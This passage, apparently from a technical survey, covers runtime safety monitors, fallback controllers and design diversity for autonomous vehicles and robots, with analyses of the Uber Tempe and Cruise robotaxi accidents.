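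Suppose the monitor can brake, lock the arm, do both or do nothing. Three warning states with four options each give 64 possible sets of rules. The model checker looks for a set that makes the catastrophic state unreachable while letting the robot reach all the others. The second requirement rules out locking the arm permanently, which would be safe but useless. A good solution is to brake when the arm is out and the speed is near the limit, and to lock the folded arm when the speed is near or above the limit. The proof assumes that braking takes effect before the robot crosses the limit, so engineers have to choose a large enough margin.

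### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in how much they compute during operation and how much they disturb the task.

| Method | Guarantee if the model is right | Computing during operation | Interference with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bag | No accepted command breaks a stated rule | Very low | Blocks commands without supplying better ones |
| Simplex with a precomputed region | The fallback can always recover | Low | Switches completely, and often too early |
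| Simplex that predicts reachable states online | The fallback can always recover | High and hard to bound | Switches later, because it considers only the current situation |
| Barrier function filter | The system stays in the safe region | An optimisation at every step | Makes the smallest change, but commands can flicker near the boundary |
| Shield | The model never enters a forbidden state | Low, after heavy computation beforehand | Blocks only actions that could lead to a marked state |
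| Synthesised monitor rules | The model never enters a catastrophic state | Low | Leaves the robot able to reach every other state |

Jäger and colleagues point out that a filter's optimisation can be solved quickly for some machines, but for others there is no reliable limit on how long it takes. Its constraints can also conflict, leaving no permitted command. They are also wary of blending, which avoids an abrupt switch by gradually changing the mix of the two controllers' commands. If the main controller steers left around a litter bin and the fallback steers right, an equal mix sends the machine straight into it.

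Researchers working on a delivery robot prefer Simplex for small onboard computers and try to make it less conservative. The robot must stay within one metre of its planned path. The region of states from which a fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they compute a separate region in advance for each range of curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor combines only the regions that match the path ahead. It also checks two fallbacks with different settings and lets the main controller continue if either could recover from the predicted next state.

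In tests on a real robot whose main controller was a neural network trained to imitate another driver, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The design seems a sensible compromise, although safety then depends on estimating the bend correctly.

### Putting neural networks behind a monitor

A fallback is little use if the same fault stops both it and the main controller. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) therefore use a hypervisor, a small program that controls access to the hardware, to divide one computer into two isolated parts. The neural networks run in one part, and the monitor, the fallback and the connections to the motors are in the other. If the networks' part crashes or responds late, the other part can still drive.

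Their first machine balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. For this system, they approximate the recoverable region by an ellipsoid:

*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

The state *x* contains two angles and two speeds, and the matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left-hand side is near zero when the pendulum is balanced and rises as the state approaches the edge of the region. When the value reaches 1, the monitor switches control to the fallback. It switches back only when the value falls below 0.1, so that the controllers don't keep alternating. In a demonstration, a push sent the neural controller towards instability, and the fallback brought the pendulum back.

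The monitor checked only the pendulum's current state, not the states it could reach by the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting those states. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited, the ellipsoid was smaller than the true region, and the problem never arose in their experiments. This is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but the same shortcut left the car in the braking example 1.8 metres short. Timing was also tight, because a full exchange between the two parts took up to 3.98 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control period.

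Their second machine is a rover that drives along corridors using a laser scanner and can reach about 3 metres per second. The monitor defines three zones by distance to the nearest obstacle. It limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the first zone and 1 metre per second in the second. In the third, it stops the rover until a person approves a restart. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within one 0.1-second scanning period. In another run, a simulated attacker doubled the neural network's speed commands. The monitor reduced them near walls, and the rover completed the course.

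These demonstrations don't measure reliability, and the rover's protection at the sides relied partly on the controller that the design was supposed to distrust. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers made the side zones smaller to avoid constant stops. They justified this partly by noting that the neural network never commands more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed that limit, though the rover still got through.

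### A monitor that has to see

All of these monitors need the positions of obstacles, and one that gets them from the main controller's perception software will miss the same pedestrians the controller does.

One reply is that the monitor can use much simpler perception, because it only has to detect that something is in the way, not recognise it as a pedestrian. Perception Simplex, a design that *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on, uses a conventional program to find obstacles in laser scans. Its designers proved that the program detects any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the program. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. At 25.3 metres, where the car in the braking example has to react, an obstacle must be at least 45 centimetres tall for detection to be guaranteed. To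 protect against shorter obstacles, the car must drive more slowly.

The proof assumes that the scanner works and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Törngren and colleagues want the supervisor to have its own reliable sensors, but doubt that it can make up for every limitation of the main channel. They warn that simpler, more defensive perception can create new hazards by raising false alarms.

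Some ambiguity remains however the monitor works. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a theoretical draft without experiments, prove a limit for situations that look alike but require different decisions. Let *α* be the probability that the monitor approves a crossing when a car is coming, and *β* the probability that it refuses when the road is empty. Let *δ* measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

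*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

The monitor approves with probability 1 − *β* when the road is empty. An approaching car can lower that probability by at most *δ*, so *α*, the probability of approval when a car is coming, is at least 1 − *β* − *δ*. If fog reduces *δ* to 0.1 and the owners want the robot to cross an empty road 95% of the time, the monitor will approve at least 85% of crossings when a car is coming. No monitor can avoid this with the same data. The robot has to choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as waiting, or use a fallback. Its designers can also rule out one of the situations in advance, for instance by keeping it off roads with fast traffic.

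The draft also describes a mistake that designers could easily make when a planner offers several proposals. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe paths. If the planner submits ten unsafe paths and the errors are independent, the probability that the monitor approves at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 paths, it is about 92%. Even a planner that isn't malicious can cause this by trying again after a rejection.

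Wan and colleagues recommend computing the set of safe actions before looking at any of the planner's proposals. The set should contain only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the sensor data. The number of proposals then makes no difference, and developers can retrain or replace the planner without repeating the safety argument for the monitor. That would help companies that update their software every month. The approach requires that the planner has no other way to control the motors and that the monitor checks every proposal, even when the planner reports high confidence.

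### When stopping is not safe

Törngren and colleagues point out that a fallback that only brakes can be dangerous, for example when the car is in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. Their supervisor can therefore drive in a limited way, for instance to the side of the road. It continuously monitors the surroundings and plans its manoeuvres so that it is ready to take over.

Such a fallback is harder to verify than a brake, but it has to work only briefly. If its hardware fails at random, on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a 30-second manoeuvre is about one in 1.2 million. This calculation doesn't apply to a design fault that becomes active whenever the manoeuvre begins. The supervisor can also fail before it is needed. In one version of the design, the supervisor regularly signals to the main channel that it is working, and the car moves to a safe state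 if the signal stops.

A fighter aircraft can't stop in flight. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed, has protected F-16 pilots since 2014. The unverified controller here is usually the pilot, who may be disoriented or may have fainted in a tight turn. The system continuously predicts the path an automatic recovery would take and compares it with a stored terrain map. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

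By 2019, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin had credited Auto GCAS with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft in seven incidents. This is strong evidence that a fallback can work outside the laboratory, but it doesn't measure coverage because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent. Auto GCAS also has an easier task than an automated car. Because terrain doesn't move, the system can get much of the information from a stored map that a car has to get from its sensors.

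A swerving lorry can leave a car with no safe option, so the recoverability condition has to be based on assumed limits on what other road users will do. If the monitor had to allow for every oncoming vehicle swerving, the car could never use a two-way road.

### How much caution a task can bear

Operators may switch off a monitor that intervenes frequently. The designers of Auto GCAS recognised this, so they required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. It therefore waits until almost the last moment when a recovery would still work.

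Perception Simplex is more prone to unnecessary braking because it can't tell which lane an obstacle is in. In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, with a harmless obstacle parked in a neighbouring lane, the car completed its route in only 1 of 10 runs because the safety layer kept making it brake.

The new design lets the safety layer use lane markings detected by the neural network. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. With this design, the car completed 7 of 10 runs. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane and the neural network failed to detect it, the unprotected car crashed in all 10 runs. The two protected designs never crashed, but they also never completed the route because each run ended once the car had stopped.

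Safety engineers normally forbid a verified component to rely on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues argue that such reliance is acceptable if the unverified function neither provides input to the protected function nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this test because obstacle detection doesn't use its output. They add that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway.

The argument works when only obstacle detection fails. But if both functions fail, the safety layer may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake for it, where the older design would have stopped. The paper includes this extra risk in its formula and accepts it in exchange for fewer needless stops. The size of the risk depends on how often both functions fail together. In these simulations, one neural network produced both outputs, so joint failures may not be rare.

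A safer way to reduce interference is to send information about the missed obstacle from the safety layer to the planner. The safety layer requests a new plan and checks it before allowing it. In a separate simulation with a planner that could accept such information, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. The safety layer doesn't rely on the planner being correct, and it can still brake if the new plan is bad or arrives too late.

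### Safe commands that defeat the mission

A monitor that only prevents collisions will let a vehicle drive safely to the wrong place. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal with limited fuel. They inserted faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste fuel.

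One monitor for an autonomous car predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. Without a monitor, the car succeeded in 44% of 108 runs. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety also achieved 44% and detected none of the mission faults. The predictive monitor raised success to 73%. Predicting one step ahead gave 52%, while four steps gave 72% and longer predictions added almost nothing.

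Rejecting more commands also means rejecting some good ones. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. These figures are rough because the reported averages appear to come from only six runs per setting.

The fallback had taken over at some point in all 30 runs that still failed. Tsai and Hariri mainly blame its limited ability to recover, but they also list late or missing detection of the mission fault in nine of the runs. In 24 of the runs, the car violated its driving safety limits, which is the main thing a fallback should prevent. This fallback kept to its lane and slowed down, but the monitor never checked whether that would be enough given the car's state at the time of the takeover.

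## Does diverse redundancy tolerate design faults?

A fallback controller is usually much simpler than the controller it protects. Designers can also use design diversity, which means building two or more full versions of a component in the hope that a design fault in one is absent from the others. The benefit depends on how often the versions fail at the same time.

Identical copies work well against physical faults. A delivery robot with three range finders can use the middle reading, and water is unlikely to get into all three at once. Three copies of its planner would not help with the missing driveway rule, because every copy would lack it. This is a common-cause failure, in which redundant components fail for one shared reason.

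Copies of a program that share a fault sometimes avoid failing together if they run slightly out of step. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on loosely coupled machines. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many of them happened only in a temporary state that the two machines did not share. The driveway rule is missing in every state, so the robot needs a differently written planner.

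### Three ways to combine versions

Suppose three teams each write a program that calculates the distance the delivery robot needs to stop. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) describes three main ways to combine such programs.

A recovery block runs one program at a time. The robot saves its state, runs the program and applies an acceptance test to the result, for instance checking that the stopping distance is no shorter than the brakes could achieve on dry ground. If the result fails, the robot restores the saved state and runs the next program. This takes little computing power when the first program's result passes, but it catches only errors that the acceptance test can detect.

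In N-version programming, all the programs run on the same inputs and a voter takes the majority result. If they return 2.7, 2.7 and 27 metres, the voter picks 2.7. Nobody has to write an acceptance test, but correct results must be nearly identical. At Termini station in Rome, three computers vote on the commands for signals and points, using programs that different teams wrote in different languages. If one computer disagrees with the other two, a separate circuit cuts the power to its transmitter.

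In a self-checking pair, two programs run side by side and compare results. If they disagree, the comparison can't show which one is wrong, so the pair shuts itself off and another pair takes over.

All three methods fail if the programs make the same mistake. A recovery block also fails if the acceptance test shares the program's mistake, for example if both assume dry ground. A voter can go wrong when correct programs round their numbers differently.

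Diversity costs less than one might expect. Powell and colleagues cite a real system in which it added 42% to 71% to the cost of development from functional specification to system test. Testers can save some work by comparing the versions' outputs and investigating only the disagreements, but they then miss any mistake that all the versions share.

### The Airbus A320

The flight controls of the Airbus A320 use self-checking pairs. Each flight control computer has two lanes, called control and monitor, and each lane has its own processor, memory and program. According to Powell and colleagues, they work as follows:

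1. Both lanes receive the same inputs and calculate a command for a control surface, such as the elevators that pitch the nose up or down.
2. Each lane checks that the other agrees.
3. If they agree, the control lane sends its command to the surface.
4. If they disagree, the computer disconnects its output.
5. The other computers notice the failure because they no longer receive its regular "I'm alive" messages, and the next one in a fixed order takes over.

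Four such computers can control pitch. They are of two types, with different processors and manufacturers. Each type runs two different programs, so there are four different pitch control programs. If every computer fails, the pilots still have a limited manual backup.

Comparison suits this task because two correct programs with the same inputs should calculate nearly the same elevator angle. Disconnecting a computer is also safe, as long as another is ready to take over.

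By 2001, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in the safety-critical systems that used diverse software. Littlewood and colleagues treat this as weak evidence, because nobody knows how well a single version would have performed in the same aircraft and trains. The A320's certification did not rely on software diversity, which was only an extra reason for confidence.

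Boeing used different processors in the redundant computers of its 777 but decided against separate software versions. Keeping the versions independent would have meant restricting communication between its software engineers and its system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Separate versions don't protect against these mistakes, because teams that work from the same wrong requirement will write programs that give the same wrong answer.

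### An experiment with 27 programs

If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tests this assumption.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter the same faults out of all of them.

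The researchers ran the surviving programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimate that a million inputs correspond to about 20 years of use if the radar detects something unusual every ten minutes.

The programs failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs, and six of them never failed. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed together on about 130 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

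About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, some programs used an angle to check whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot the 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic. But the cosines of 0 and 1 degree differ by only 0.00015, so a program with limited precision can treat different angles as equal. The specification did not cause either mistake.

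### The dispute

The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avižienis, later the first author of the fault taxonomy used in this field. He and three former students argued that the programming process had been too casual and the 200 tests too few, and that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, with six programs in six languages, in which two programs rarely contained an identical fault.

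Nearly five years after first presenting their result, Knight and Leveson answered these points one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a voter compares outputs, and two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the Los Angeles study had tested for independence. Its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

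The reply gives one side of the dispute, but another experiment supports it. A NASA-led team collected 20 programs from four universities, using methods close to those of the Los Angeles group, and also found that the programs' failures were not independent. Knight's university was one of the four, so the experiment was not an outside check, but one of the critics was also on the team.

The critics had a stronger case about scale. The 27 programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Experience did not obviously help, though, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for their particular problem.

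Voting still improved reliability in both experiments. A system of three versions fails when at least two of them fail, so if each version fails independently with probability *p*, the system fails with probability of about 3*p*². The table compares this prediction with the measured rates.

| Experiment | Average failure rate of one program | Three programs, if independent | Three programs, measured |
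|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.0000015 | 0.00004 |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.00011 | 0.0002 |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, three programs together failed about 17 times less often than one, but they would have failed nearly 500 times less often if their failures had been independent. In the NASA experiment, the measured failure rate was only about twice the rate predicted under independence.

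These figures count a vote without a correct majority as a failure. One of the critics objected that if two programs fail in different ways, the voter finds no majority and gives no result, which is better than a wrong one. The objection is fair for a system with a fallback, such as the A320. A robot in the middle of a road needs an answer, so Knight and Leveson's definition is the right one for it.

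### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why programs written independently don't fail independently. Of all the programs that competent teams might write for a given specification, a proportion *θ*(*x*) would fail on input *x*. This proportion is close to zero for easy inputs and larger for hard ones.

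Pick two programs at random from this population. On a particular input *x*, each fails with probability *θ*(*x*), and because the teams worked separately, both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². To get the overall probability, average over all the inputs that occur in use:

P(both fail) = E[*θ*²]

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(*θ*) = E[*θ*²] − (E[*θ*])². Rearranging gives

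P(both fail) = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The term (E[*θ*])² is the square of the average failure probability, which is how often two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least that often. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard, which is implausible for almost any real task.

Suppose each version fails with probability 0.1 on the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. The average failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.000001 of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, a hundred times as many. When one version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other version has a 10% chance of failing too. A second version therefore still prevents nine out of ten failures,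 if the system can tell which version is correct.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a more gradual example, in which no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail and the average failure probability is 0.0002. Voting among five versions reduces failures about a hundredfold, whereas the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold if versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume what share of programs would fail on each input, because nobody had measured it.

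Voting increases the chance of failure on inputs for which more than half of all programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on a certain input, a majority vote among three versions fails with probability 3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³ = 0.648, and adding more versions brings this probability closer to 1.

The formula describes the average over all possible pairs. A particular pair may happen to fail on entirely different inputs, but the developers would have to demonstrate this. Butler and Finelli show how misleading a test with no joint failures can be. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failures.

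The cost of writing many versions has always discouraged people, but language models have changed that. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with generating many programs from one specification. The Eckhardt-Lee model suggests caution, because programs from one language model are samples from that language model's own population. If it tends to omit the 180-degree case, many of the samples will omit it too. More versions from the same language model then add little, while a version from a different source might add a lot.

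### Two planners for one rover

Design faults in an autonomous robot are hardest to rule out in the planner, because it depends so heavily on its knowledge of actions and their effects. Researchers at LAAS tried to make a planner tolerate faults in this knowledge.

Voting was not an option because correct planners can produce different plans. For example, three correct planners might work out a delivery round. One visits the baker first, another starts with the chemist, and the third takes a longer route to avoid a busy road. All three plans are good, but a voter would reject them because no two agree. Voting on each step separately would be worse, because a step from one plan may make no sense after a step from another.

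The researchers therefore used a scheme similar to a recovery block. A small coordinating program asks one planner for a plan and switches to another planner when it detects an error. Powell and colleagues list four ways to detect one:

- a watchdog timer notices that the planner is taking too long;
- a plan analyser checks the plan against stated rules before the robot carries it out;
- a failure detector notices that an action in the plan has failed;
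- a goal checker verifies that the robot has actually achieved its goals.

If every planner fails in a row from the same starting state, the coordinator calls an operator and the robot can go to a safe state. Otherwise, the coordinator keeps planners that have failed, because an unexpected obstacle can make a good plan fail and a faulty planner may work well in other situations.

The prototype had two planners that used the same search engine but different models of the rover's world. One model was mature and described positions by coordinates, so the rover could move between any two points. The other was new and used named places, such as the starting point and the site of each photograph. The prototype had no plan analyser because designing one was a separate research problem.

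The team compared two simulated rovers, one with only the mature model and the other with both models and the coordinator. Each had to photograph rocks, send data to an orbiter during fixed time windows and return to its starting point, while avoiding unknown obstacles. The researchers injected 28 faults, one at a time, into the mature model on both rovers. For each fault, they combined four missions with four worlds of increasing difficulty and ran each combination three times, because timing differences can change the outcome, for a total of 48 runs.

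With a fault present, the rover with two models failed 41% fewer missions in the three simpler worlds and 29% fewer when the hardest world was included. A mission counted as failed if the rover missed any goal. The reduction was smaller with the hardest world included because its long, thin obstacles often caused planners to fail even without an injected fault. *Fault tolerant planning*, an article on the same approach, reports that the fault tolerance mechanisms had no significant effect on performance.

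However, the redundant rover with a fault still did worse than a rover with a single fault-free model. It had no plan analyser, so it detected most bad plans only when they failed during execution, and by then some goals could be out of reach. For example, if a bad plan sends the rover the wrong way for five minutes, the orbiter may have passed before the other planner takes over. Removing the fault beforehand would have been better than tolerating it, provided the fault was known.

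The Eckhardt-Lee model reveals a limitation of the experiment, which is that the researchers put faults only into the mature model, so the other model was always free of the injected fault. The results show how well the rover can detect an error and switch planners, but not how often two people who model the same rover would make the same mistake. For example, switching planners would not help if both people forgot that batteries drain faster in the cold.

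### Neural networks

The Eckhardt-Lee model also applies to neural networks, with training in place of programming. Training the same network many times from different random starting weights produces a population of slightly different networks, and *θ*(*x*) is the proportion of them that miss the pedestrian in image *x*.

Suppose the training images include hardly any pedestrians at dusk. In use, 1% of images show a pedestrian at dusk, and 80% of the trained networks miss the pedestrian. A single network then misses a pedestrian in 0.8% of images. Two networks both miss the pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.64% of images, so the second network prevents only a fifth of the misses. A majority vote among three networks misses the pedestrian in 0.9% of images, which is slightly worse than a single network. Random starting weights make networks differ on borderline images, but a gap in the training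 data affects all of them.

Diversity is more promising when developers deliberately vary whatever caused the gap. They can collect training data separately, in different seasons or cities, or use a different kind of program. The conventional laser program in Perception Simplex has no training data, so it can't share a gap in the neural network's data. But the simulations by Bansal and colleagues, like the planner experiment, tested the response to a fault in one component. They didn't measure how often both components would miss the same obstacle on a road.

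To find out how often two diverse detectors fail together, developers have to run both on the same inputs and count the joint misses. Suppose each detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and both miss the same 40. If the misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be one. The second detector catches 60 of the first one's 100 misses, and this 60% coverage is useful but far below the 99% that independence implies. Coverage can be much lower at dusk or in rain, so developers also have to count joint misses separately for each condition. The pedestrian labels have to come from a source other than the detectors' own data. If people label the camera images by eye, the count omits any pedestrian they can't see in the images.

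Two detectors also can't settle a disagreement by voting. If one reports a pedestrian and the other doesn't, the cautious choice is to brake. The robot then misses a pedestrian only when both detectors do, but it brakes whenever either one reports a pedestrian who isn't there. If each detector makes that error in 1% of empty scenes, the robot brakes unnecessarily in up to 2% of them.

### Different kinds of sensor

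A camera and a laser find different situations hard, and the model can represent this with two functions, *θ*(camera) and *θ*(laser). The same derivation gives

P(both fail) = E[*θ*(camera)] × E[*θ*(laser)] + Cov(*θ*(camera), *θ*(laser))

For two different sensors, the covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the sensors tend to fail in the same situations, but unlike a variance it can also be negative, if situations that are hard for the camera are easy for the laser. Different sensors can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which two programs from the same population can't do on average.

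Suppose low sun affects 1% of the delivery robot's journeys and gives the camera a 10% chance of missing an obstacle. Heavy spray affects another 1% and gives the laser the same chance of missing one. If each sensor misses obstacles only in its own difficult condition, and the two conditions never coincide, the sensors never miss the same obstacle.

If fog also affects 0.1% of journeys and gives both sensors a 10% chance of a miss, they miss the same obstacle on 0.001 × 0.1² = 0.00001 of journeys, about eight times the independent estimate. Two cameras with separately written software would do so on 0.00011 of journeys, because low sun and fog affect both cameras. Pairing the camera with a laser therefore leads to far fewer joint misses than pairing it with a second camera, but fog, which is only a small part of the bad weather, now accounts for all of them. More cameras and lasers of the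 same kinds would still be unreliable in fog, so the designers might add radar, which works on a different principle, or not use the robot in fog.

The calculation covers only what the sensors themselves miss. If a single neural network combines the camera and laser data, a fault in that network can cause the system to miss an obstacle that both sensors detected. A shared power supply or clock can also stop both sensors at once.

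## What do failures in the field show?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the faults. Accident reports cover unplanned faults in machines that had already passed their developers' tests. The reports are detailed enough to show which protections worked, but only some failures lead to one.

### How often robots fail

Early field robots often broke down. In the early 2000s, Carlson and Murphy, whose work the LAAS researchers cite, collected failure records for ground robots in search and rescue and in military trials. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on what counted as a failure.

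Underwater gliders, which work alone for weeks at a time, have a better record. *A Fault Tolerant Control Architecture Based on Fault Trees* (Hereau, Godary-Dejean and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 297 glider missions around the world. About one in six missions (49) ended with a critical problem, and nine gliders never came back.

Robotaxis seem far more reliable, partly because Waymo's figure counts only injury crashes, while Carlson and Murphy counted breakdowns. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would mean one in roughly 100,000 hours at an average of 15 miles per hour. This rate leaves out cases where a robotaxi stops for no good reason and blocks a junction.

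### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

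| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Sometimes a vehicle, sometimes an unknown object | Sometimes along the next lane, sometimes nowhere |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
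| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software never recognised her as one. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was walking across the road. Discarding those positions was a development fault, and so was the designers' failure to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

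The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and built it up gradually. If avoiding a collision required exceeding those limits, it suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator, in case the detected hazard was false or the operator took over. If it still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed the vehicle gently rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

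The one-second pause began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the woman, based on the recorded speeds. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 8.4 metres per second squared. That is above the software's limit but below the 9 that police found the car could achieve on that road, so immediate full braking would have stopped the car just before it reached her. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour instead of 39.

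The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

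That left the operator as the only fallback. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, including five of the last six seconds before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had reason to doubt this fallback, because its occasional video checks had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and the previous autumn it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

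More road testing might not have exposed the software faults, since Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators they routinely met people crossing mid-road. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian, which may be why the faults had not caused a serious accident before. A staged test with someone pushing a bicycle would have been a better way to find the faults. Uber knew about the hazard, because it trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers.

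After the accident, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, account for jaywalking, and stop suppressing braking. Uber put a second person back in each car and added a camera that detected when the driver looked away. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which suggests it could have kept this protection all along. According to Uber's simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but this was only a regression test on the accident that prompted the changes.

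### The robotaxi that pulled over

The fallbacks in Tempe did too little. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco worsened a person's injuries by carrying out a recovery action.

A human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over to the side of the road, and dragged the woman underneath it for about six metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

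Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. After a collision, the software could either make an emergency stop or move to the outermost lane. It selected the second response because it had estimated the woman's position incorrectly and classified the impact as a side collision. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it still had no need to move, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, and it pulled over instead of stopping.

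Another mechanism, a comparison of wheel speeds, ended the manoeuvre. The woman's body was holding back a wheel, and when the software detected the mismatch, it entered a degraded mode and stopped the robotaxi. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the robotaxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. The check detected a problem with the vehicle's motion without identifying the person causing it. Simple checks like this can be useful because they don't depend on recognising the situation.

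It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concludes that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the first collision. But that collision happened 2.9 seconds before the second, and Exponent calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough. The robotaxi started braking only 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent is probably right that a human driver would have hit her too, because people need longer to react, but that doesn't show that the robotaxi couldn't have avoided her.

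Koopman also criticises the robotaxi's behaviour before either collision. It sped up while the woman was walking across its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It lost track of her after the other car hit her.

Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Under the rule for failure-free tests, that record supports a claim of less than one such injury per 1.7 million miles or so. It provides even less evidence about the pull-over, because no earlier drive had tested what the robotaxi would do after injuring a pedestrian. Testers could have found the fault without predicting the whole sequence of events, which staff called an "insane hypothetical". They could have put a dummy under a stationary car, inserted an error in the map and checked whether the car moved.

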